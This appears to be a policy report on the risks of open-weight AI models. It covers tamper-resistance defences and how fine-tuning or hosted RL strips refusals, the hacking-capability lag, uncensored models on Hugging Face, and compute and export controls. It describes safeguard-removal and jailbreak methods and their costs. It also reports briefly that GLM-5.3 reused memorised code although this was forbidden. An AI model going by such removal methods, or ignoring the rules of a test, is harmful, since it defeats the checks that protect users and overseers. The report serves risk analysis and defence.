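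An attacker can get around TokenBuncher by starting with supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on the model's own attempts. To counter this, Feng and colleagues combine TokenBuncher with a self-destructive defence and find that the attacked model becomes useless. But no defence that Zloczower's team tested against supervised training held up across all four models. TokenBuncher may still be worth having if it forces attackers to use a clumsier method, though TamperBench's results suggest that supervised fine-tuning may not be much clumsier.

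*Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead protects commercial RL services, where the customer supplies tasks and a scoring rule and the company runs the training on its own machines. The researchers used one such service, Tinker, to remove the refusals from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which raised its harmfulness score on one benchmark from under 1% to 79%. They estimate that such an attack can cost as little as $20.

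Their defence tests the customer's scoring rule. Among the model's own answers, the company secretly mixes a few openly harmful ones written by another model, and then calculates

δ = (average score of the planted answers) − (average score of the model's own answers).

Suppose the planted answers average 8 out of 10 and the model's own cautious answers average 1. The difference, δ, is 7, so the customer's scoring rule evidently rewards harm. Whenever δ is zero or more, the company reverses the scores, so training pushes the model away from the behaviour the customer wanted. An honest customer's scoring rule should score the planted answers lower than the model's own, which makes δ negative and leaves training unaffected.

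In tests that mixed harmful requests with three harmless tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website, the defence reduced the average harmfulness score from 49.7 to 14.5 and left performance on the harmless tasks about the same. Results varied considerably between runs, particularly on the shopping task. The researchers also tried to beat their own defence by giving low scores to any answer that looked suspiciously harmful. This backfired because it also lowered the scores of some of the model's own harmful answers, which an attacker wants to encourage. But they tested only one such attack, and their mathematical analysis implies that an attacker who was better at recognising the planted answers would escape detection more often.

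*Bait* can't protect weights that someone has downloaded, because the attacker runs the training and no one else can plant anything. It could still hinder people who use a hosted service because they lack the hardware or skill to train a model themselves.

The TokenBuncher and *Bait* teams deserve credit for attacking their own defences. The TAR paper also tested its defence against 26 attacks, yet outsiders broke it by repeating some of them. Until other groups have tried to break TokenBuncher and *Bait*, the reported results are best read as upper limits on how well these defences work.

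### How high the cost has to be

No safe is unbreakable, and people still buy them. A defence in the weights does its job if breaking it costs more than the attacker can afford. That cost is roughly

C = r × n × c + D + S,

where r is the number of training runs, n the number of steps in each, c the cost of a step, D the cost of the data and S the cost of the necessary skill.

Computing costs little for the models in these experiments. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't much training, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They are more hopeful about the cost of data, D. Creating the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000, and they think good training data for a real attack might cost tens of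 thousands of dollars and require experts. Strong teacher models could lower that cost, as they did in the chemistry experiment.

Each training step costs more on a larger model, but the forum post's author knew of no rigorous study of how many steps it takes to overcome a larger model's resistance. Suppose a model is 100 times as large as those in *Deep Ignorance*, and each step costs about 100 times as much. If the attack takes the same number of steps, it costs $20,000. If larger models learn faster and it takes a tenth as many, it costs $2,000. Either sum would deter a curious teenager, but not the attacker OpenAI imagined, who has a seven-figure budget.

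GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, points out that coding agents lower the skill needed to retrain a model. Someone who once needed an experienced engineer may now need only a subscription to a coding agent and a willingness to keep trying. Defences that rely on an attacker giving up after a failed run, as TAR did, are the most exposed, because an agent can try again with very little human effort.

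A defence reduces marginal risk most when it protects the most capable open-weight model in a dangerous field, and it loses much of its value once an unprotected model matches that capability.

Someone who breaks a defence can publish the altered weights, which everyone else can then use for free. The budget that matters is therefore that of the best-equipped person willing to share, rather than that of a typical criminal. A defence that takes even an expert several months to break would still be useful, because it would allow more time to prepare.

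### No agreed rating

Open-weight models have no standard rating for tamper resistance, so a developer who calls a model "tamper-resistant" may mean that it withstands 50 steps of training or 10,000, by one method or by many. Safes do have such ratings. Qi and colleagues give the example of TL-15, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover explosives or longer attacks.

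A comparable rating for models would have to specify the kinds of tampering, the attacker's budget, the number of repeated attempts, and how much usefulness the model can lose before an attack counts as a failure. It would also need testers who don't work for the developer. Researchers have built some of these parts. TamperBench supplies a common set of attacks and a limit on lost usefulness. *TamperTest*, a framework presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measures a model throughout an attack and summarizes the result as a single figure, the tamper resistance integral. Measuring throughout the attack is useful because a model that fails after 3,000 steps is harder to break than one that fails after 30. But a single figure could mislead if a high score reflects a delay that costs the attacker only a few dollars.

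A rating would also have to cover threats other than fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can often get what they want with fewer resources by manipulating its prompts or internal representations. A model might score very well on resisting training and still fail within minutes against those methods.

Developers have published little that outsiders could check. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public documents that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested how dangerous their models became once someone had removed the safeguards. A public testing standard would have drawbacks, because developers could tune their models to pass the published attacks, and the most informative biology questions should not be published. Independent testers could keep part of the test secret and report only the result. Without some test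 of this kind, a government that funds work on safer open models can't tell whether the models are safer.

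## What tests and observation show about released open-weight models

The British and American governments have tested the strongest open-weight models soon after release, mostly for hacking skill, and found them several months behind the best closed models. Journalists and researchers have also looked at what people do with published weights. This evidence is much patchier, because people share modified models openly but run them in private.

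### Measuring the lag

To measure the capability lag, an evaluator gives open and closed models the same tasks and finds the earliest closed model that did at least as well as the open one. The lag is then

L = t_open − t_closed,

the difference between the two release dates.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It began with 70 narrow tasks, each testing a skill such as cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest were suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the eight hardest required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag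 of four months. V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

The evaluators also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. From both tests together, AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of models from January to September 2025.

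The open-weight models were also cheaper to run than the closed ones. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could run V4-Pro more than 40 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run.

A larger computing budget might help open-weight models make up for their lag. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured how long the hardest tasks each model can handle would take a human. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail by the same 5.7 months, so they can handle tasks about half as long. But giving one closed model five times as many tokens raised its task length from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If open-weight models gain as much from extra computing,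 an attacker could more than make up for the lag by spending more. Extra computing doesn't solve every problem, though. On AISI's network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

An open-weight model can be only a few months behind the best closed models and still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 was four months behind when it came out, but two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the milestones on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview reached 57%. ExploitBench asks models to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The four-month lag was based on how quickly open-weight models had matched February's closed models, so it could not be used to predict how soon they would match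 April's.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. These scores include credit for partial progress, such as making the browser crash. Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

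On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. Success on a real network would be less likely, because the simulation has no human defenders, doesn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route to the goal.

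Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The institutes had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but ordinary customers have to get past those safeguards. The practical gap between Kimi K3 and a closed model is therefore smaller for an attacker than the difference in their scores.

### GLM-5.3 and the disagreement over months

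Open-weight models came close to April's closed models on at least some tests when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August. In September, Anthropic's researchers compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit, meaning a working attack on a flaw, in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never succeeded.

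In a less formal test, one of the researchers had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, giving it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for a competitor of Z.ai, so their presentation of the results should be treated with some caution. But CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

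Other evaluators put GLM-5.3 further behind closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that its score on an index of several hacking tests matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In Irregular's testing, closed models had begun to make similar progress with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

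Estimates of the lag in general ability differ too. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Ability | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
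| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several hacking tests combined | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Building exploits | Just under 5 months, for a near match |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Several hacking tests combined | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best available since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

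Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. A model can be close to the best at building browser exploits but further behind at running a long operation. Tests of the same skill can also give different results. In AISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched several closed models, including Opus 4.6. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes ten private security-testing scenarios on which the older GLM 5.1 did better than Opus 4.6.

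AISI found that open-weight models' lag behind the leading models had clearly shrunk in hacking, but Epoch AI's estimates of the lag in general ability, in *Open-weight models*, rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The 2026 results for hacking suggest a lag of about four to eight months. Trailing developers have stayed that close despite having much less computing power than the leading developers.

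### Why the tests understate the worst case

None of the government evaluators fine-tuned the open-weight models before testing them. AISI says its setup probably slightly underestimates the models' maximum ability, because it made no special effort to elicit that ability. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the model's built-in refusals intact and describes the safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

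Removing refusals would probably have changed the hacking scores very little. GLM-5.2 turned down most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks in the same assessment. AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Training that adds skill could matter much more, and GLM-5.3 is an example. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's scores on exploitation tests were more than double those of GLM-5.2. It attributes all the gains to post-training, since both models share the same base. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

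This is very different from OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss in 2025, when training on a few hundred hacking exercises added almost nothing. GLM-5.2 was a much better agent to begin with, and Z.ai presumably trained it on far more than a few hundred exercises. The company says the hacking ability emerged from general post-training faster than expected, although Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model for such work. If Z.ai's description is right, an outsider might improve an open-weight model's hacking by training it on ordinary programming. That outsider could have started from GLM-5.2's public weights in June, but would have needed something like Z.ai's staff, training tasks and computing power.

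CAISI's method for combining test results helps to show how further training could shorten the lag. It gives each model a capability C and each task a difficulty D, such that

p / (1 − p) = 10^((C − D)/400),

where p is the chance of success. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, and a gain of 120 points roughly doubles them. If further training adds Δ points and the best closed models improve by s points a month, the lag after training is

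L′ = L − Δ/s.

Suppose, hypothetically, that an open-weight model is five months behind the best closed models, which gain 40 points a month, and that an attacker's training doubles its odds of success on every task. That training adds about 120 points, or three months of progress, so the modified model is two months behind. Nobody has published a measurement of Δ for a strong 2026 model modified by an outsider.

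Some features of the tests make models look more dangerous than they are. Irregular separately tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws in open-source software, and its reviewers found that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined. In some runs the code gave the model an early clue, and in others it supported something the model had already found. In other tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though this was explicitly forbidden. Scores obtained this way are a weaker guide to how well the model would do on private software it had never seen. Irregular saw closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation could make open models' lag behind closed ones look either larger or smaller than it is.

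### What defenders can do with the time

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview from April 2026, is the clearest use of the preparation window so far. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3's weights became public less than five months after the project began.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the repair. If a is the time before defenders get access to the closed model, f the time they need to find and fix a flaw, and i the time users take to install the fix, the margin left is

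M = L − (a + f + i).

With a lag of five months, an organisation has one month to spare if it gets access after one month, spends two months on repairs and waits another month for users to update. A hospital that takes a year to replace its software has no margin. Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights made little difference to this calculation.

Publishing a repair can also help attackers. Open-source projects often add a fix to their public code before sending the update to users, and anyone can study the change to work out what was wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this with Firefox. For six releases, it turned published fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders who use the preparation window to repair thousands of flaws therefore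 also have to deliver the repairs quickly.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a dispute over whether open-weight models help defenders enough to offset the harm from misuse. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument works best for a browser maker that can update every user automatically, while Papadatos's applies most to organisations with old equipment and few technical staff, which ransomware gangs often attack.

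### Biology

AISI warns that open-weight models' lag behind frontier models in hacking is not a reliable guide to their lag in biology. The two fields need different training data, and results in biology are much harder to check.

CAISI tested how GLM-5.2 responds to sensitive biological questions. The model answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models, but many more than the American ones, and in greater detail. CAISI measured willingness and detail but not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer could have scored as well as a right one. On GPQA, a test of general science, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview scored 93%. But all the strong models score over 90% on GPQA, so it can't show much of a gap between them, and it doesn't cover the practical knowledge needed to make a weapon.

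OpenAI's study of gpt-oss allows a rough estimate of how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in 2025. After malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss, released in August 2025, did about as well on SecureBio's written tests as o3, a closed model released that April. That implies a lag of around four months, but it is one comparison of two models from the same developer, and it is more than a year old. Governments would learn more from testing how accurately the strongest current open-weight models answer biological questions after their refusals have been removed.

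### Modified models on Hugging Face

By July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards. The news site Transformer published this count in November, and 何 (2026) relays its findings in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. The count is of uploads, not people or attacks, and many of the uploads may be small or outdated models, or repeated versions of the same one. It also leaves out models whose makers don't advertise that they removed the safeguards. The study *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) tries to find these by tracing which models people have made from others by fine-tuning, merging or compressing them.

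Hugging Face's content policy forbids models made to damage systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Other unrestricted models from the same uploader stayed up, including a version of GLM-5.3 said to refuse only 7.5% of harmful requests. The site also hosted a modified GLM-5.3 whose maker claimed to have tested it successfully on writing ransomware.

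The policy seems easiest to enforce when an uploader declares a harmful purpose. A general model with no refusals can serve the same purpose without the uploader declaring it, and such a model also has legitimate uses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told Transformer that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. The security expert Alan Woodward agreed that such models help professionals investigate flaws, but saw clear risks in giving them away. Hugging Face's experience during the OpenAI incident in July, when closed models refused to analyse malicious code, gives some support to the case for permissive models, but it doesn't show that defenders need models with every safeguard removed. Andrew Arditi, whose research identified the refusal direction inside models, has called for a middle way between complete control by developers and the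 removal of nearly all restrictions.

Uploaders' claims are weak evidence of what these models can do. Uploaders who want downloads have a reason to exaggerate, and a model that agrees to write ransomware may produce code that doesn't work. The claims matter more when the original model is strong. GLM-5.3 could already build browser exploits, so a version without refusals could be dangerous without any new capabilities.

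### The precedent of image models

Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. People also use them to make sexual images of real adults without their consent. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, July 2026) reports that researchers investigating Hugging Face found that most of the models they looked at would produce such images.

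Attempts to remove these models have had limited success. The model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face removed some after journalists asked about them, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found many similar tools still there in 2026. Most users it had identified a year earlier also seemed to have kept their accounts.

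The precedent shows that many people will modify open-weight models for harm and share the results, even when the makers earn little from it and the material is illegal. It is weaker evidence about hacking or biological weapons. Someone who trains an image model can see whether it works by looking at the pictures, and one picture is enough to hurt the victim. A network attack requires a long series of successful steps, and a biological weapon also requires materials and laboratory skill. Image abuse is also easier to detect because offenders often share the pictures, while a successful hacker leaves nothing that clearly identifies the model.

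### Attacks with open and closed models

Criminals use modified text models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier research showing that cybercriminals increasingly run malicious services on top of uncensored models. Customers of these services may never know which model they are using. Casper and colleagues also cite research that identified open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. These findings show that people build and sell such tools, but not how much damage the tools have caused or whether the criminals would have done as much without them.

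The best-documented large attack used a closed model, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic reported the cyber-espionage campaign in autumn 2025, and Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first large-scale campaign conducted almost entirely by AI. The consultancy also mentions reports from August 2026 that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous hacking tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Investigators can't tell from such an attack alone whether the attackers used an open-weight model, or whether they had trained it.

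Such cases don't show that attackers prefer closed models, because attacks made with open-weight models are harder to detect. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign because it could see the attackers' requests. No company could have seen them if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines. Suppose closed-model providers detect half of the attacks made with their models, while investigators trace 2% of attacks made with open-weight models. If attackers used both kinds equally often, the public record would contain 25 closed-model attacks for every open-weight one.

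### Who could train a model for harm

Individuals can already remove refusals, as the collections on Hugging Face show. Vonk reports that Anthropic's researchers removed them from GLM-5.3 for about $1,200. Running a model of that size takes expensive data-centre chips, but people can rent these by the hour. An individual with some skill could probably also use RL to improve a small model at one narrow task, as Normann's team did for $121 of computing. Improving a strong model's general hacking ability would take far more tasks, computing and testing than one person is likely to manage, although coding agents are reducing the work.

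A well-funded criminal group could pay for the computing to train its own model and might be able to hire the staff, but it may have little reason to. Developers release a better open-weight model every few months, so a group that spent half a year on training could end up with a model worse than one it could download for free. Training makes more sense for a narrow skill that commercial developers have no interest in improving, such as staying hidden on one type of network.

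Several states have the researchers, chips and secrecy to do all of this, and they can both train an open-weight model and use other hacking tools. They are the most likely to resemble the attacker OpenAI imagined.

There is very little public evidence that any non-state group has used RL to add harmful skill. None of the investigations described here documents a criminal group using RL this way. Uploaders advertise some models on Hugging Face for hacking, which shows that people want such models, but not how the uploaders trained them or whether the training made them better than the originals.

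### How much the silence tells

Whether the lack of documented cases is reassuring depends on how likely anyone would be to notice them. If investigators have a chance q of tracing any one attack to a modified open-weight model, the chance that they trace at least one of n attacks is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each attack has a 2% chance (q) of producing a documented case, ten attacks would produce at least one case only 18% of the time, while 200 attacks would do so 98% of the time. Finding no cases would therefore be good evidence that hundreds of such attacks had not happened, but very weak evidence that a few had not.

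For private training, q is close to zero. A group that rents chips and fine-tunes a model looks like any other customer, and it has no reason to publish the weights. CAISI has used download counts to compare how widely people adopt open-weight models. Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as DeepSeek's R1 had in its own. These counts don't measure misuse, because a single download can supply a whole criminal network and even a million downloads may all be harmless.

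A major disaster would be much harder to hide than a training run, even if investigators never identified the model behind it. The lack of a known catastrophe is therefore stronger evidence that none has happened than that nobody is preparing one. The strongest models also have a short record. GLM-5.3's weights have been public for only about three months, and complicated attacks can take longer than that to plan, discover and investigate.

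Even attacks that investigators can't trace could help show whether open-weight models are being misused. If automated attacks became much more common while closed-model providers saw no matching increase in misuse, open-weight models would be a likely explanation. To use this test, governments would need providers to report misuse consistently and victims to report attacks even when they don't know the cause.

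## What controls on computing power can and cannot reach

Fine-tuning an open-weight model for harm takes so little computing power that no practical limit on computing would stop it. Limits can still delay stronger open-weight models and make it harder to run a model on a very large scale, although developers have found several ways to reduce those effects.

### The arithmetic

Take an imaginary open-weight model with 50 billion active parameters, which are the weights it uses for each token. (Many large models contain far more weights but use only some of them at a time.) At six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining it on 20 trillion tokens takes

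6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Supervised fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the same rule. In RL, generating the attempts takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from them takes six. An RL run that generates and learns from 10 billion tokens therefore takes 8 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰, or 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

To estimate the dollar cost of these figures, suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for an Nvidia H100 during training. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a November rental price of $7.19 an hour for the B300, a newer and faster Nvidia chip.

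| Training | FLOP | Share of pretraining | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10²⁴ | All | 4.2 million | $30 million |
| RL, 10 billion tokens | 4 × 10²¹ | 1/1,500 | 2,800 | $20,000 |
| Supervised, 100 million tokens | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 1/200,000 | 21 | $150 |

A real RL run would probably take several times as many chip-hours, because chips run much less efficiently when generating text than when training on it. Failed runs would add to the cost. But even at five times the price in the table, the run would cost $100,000, well within the seven-figure budget of the attacker OpenAI imagined.

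A limit would have to be extreme to prevent such a run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) considers the effects of limiting everyone to eight H100s. That many could finish the RL run in about two weeks at the ideal rate, provided the model fitted in their memory.

### Where the law draws its lines

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The imaginary model falls below that threshold. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that alarmed American investors in early 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would put it below the threshold too. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

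Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. For the imaginary model, a third is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 500 times the RL run above and would cost about $10 million to rent. If the modifier can't find out how much computing the original took, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. Almost any attacker would stay below these limits, and one who exceeded them would be unlikely to report it.

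California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, about 17 times the computing power used for the imaginary model. California counts later fine-tuning and RL together with the original training run, so a company can't avoid the law by moving computing from pretraining to RL. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The US government has also tried to control weights directly. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, placed controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It left published weights uncontrolled because it judged that their benefits currently outweighed their risks. According to *The open weight paradox*, a post on LessWrong, the rule also exempted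 models made from published weights with up to 10²⁵ further operations or 10% of the original training compute, whichever was higher. Under that exemption, someone could have used more computing power to modify the imaginary model than its developer used to train it. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

These thresholds are a reasonable way to identify the companies that train the largest models, but lowering them to catch harmful fine-tuning would not work. A threshold of 10²¹ FLOP would cover the RL run, but it would also cover training a model with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens, which is an ordinary university project. It would still not cover the supervised run, which used less than a thirtieth of that compute.

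### Chips and the next base model

Chip controls can affect which base models attackers will be able to download next year. A company that lacks chips can improve an existing model, but it will struggle to pretrain a much larger one. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, though the restrictions have not tightened steadily. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* set conditions under which exporters could get licences to sell certain chips there. Under the rule, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers buy for use at home, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

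Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally use Nvidia chips that they couldn't import by renting them in data centres abroad. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The New York Times reported that one firm was running such chips in Johor, Malaysia, for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models.

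A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this route. Its stated purpose is to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences, except for qualifying American companies, for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS considers diversion likely.

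"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, so the limit is about 760 chips. At the ideal rate, 760 chips would take about seven and a half months to pretrain the imaginary model but less than four hours to complete the RL run. The rule is well aimed at companies that train base models, but it would not hinder a Chinese hacking group that wanted to fine-tune one. Its limit on remote access covers only customers from the listed countries, so a criminal group in Brazil could still rent chips in a foreign data centre.

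Early signs suggest that the rule will slow Chinese developers. People familiar with Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, told The Business Times that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but one source thought the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. These forecasts come from unnamed people, and companies affected by a rule have some reason to stress the damage it does.

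Slower releases would lengthen the preparation window. Suppose each new Moonshot model is five months behind the best closed model when it appears. By the time its successor arrives, it will be 11 months behind if the gap between releases is six months, and 17 months behind if the gap is a year. The benefit would be smaller if other developers released strong open-weight models in between, but the rule affects all Chinese open-weight developers at the same time.

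Chip controls can delay the next base model, but they have much less influence on what a skilled team does with the current one. On November 23, while GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. GLM-5.3's large gains in hacking had also come without a new base model.

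Controls on computing power also can't recall published weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A developer can still withdraw a closed model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. No company could have done that with GLM-5.3, because its weights are published.

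### One plan or ten thousand agents

Attackers also need computing to run a model after they have trained it. How much they need depends on what they want from it.

Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, or 10¹¹ operations per token for the imaginary model. If someone asks it to plan the production of a weapon and it writes a million tokens of reasoning and drafts, that takes 10¹⁷ FLOP. One chip could do this in about four minutes at the ideal rate, and perhaps some hours in practice. The danger of a plan depends on whether it is correct. A thousand more copies of a correct plan add very little danger, because the remaining obstacles are materials and laboratory skill, which chip controls don't affect.

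An attack on thousands of networks at once takes far more computing power, because every target needs its own agent. If 10,000 agents each generate 50 tokens a second for 30 days, they use about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, over a million times as much as the plan and more than 30 times as much as the RL run. That would occupy at least 125 chips for a month at a rental cost of about $650,000, and the real figure would be several times higher. A cloud company has a better chance of noticing a campaign of this size.

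But most criminals don't need 10,000 agents. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 for each of the short hacking tasks it could reliably solve, so $1,000 would have paid for more than 3,500 of them. Limits on computing power would have to be very tight to hinder a gang that attacks a few hundred companies. They are more useful for restricting the largest campaigns and for preserving the advantage of defenders who can run more agents than their attackers.

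### Distillation

A developer with few chips can use less computing power by distilling a stronger model. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude.

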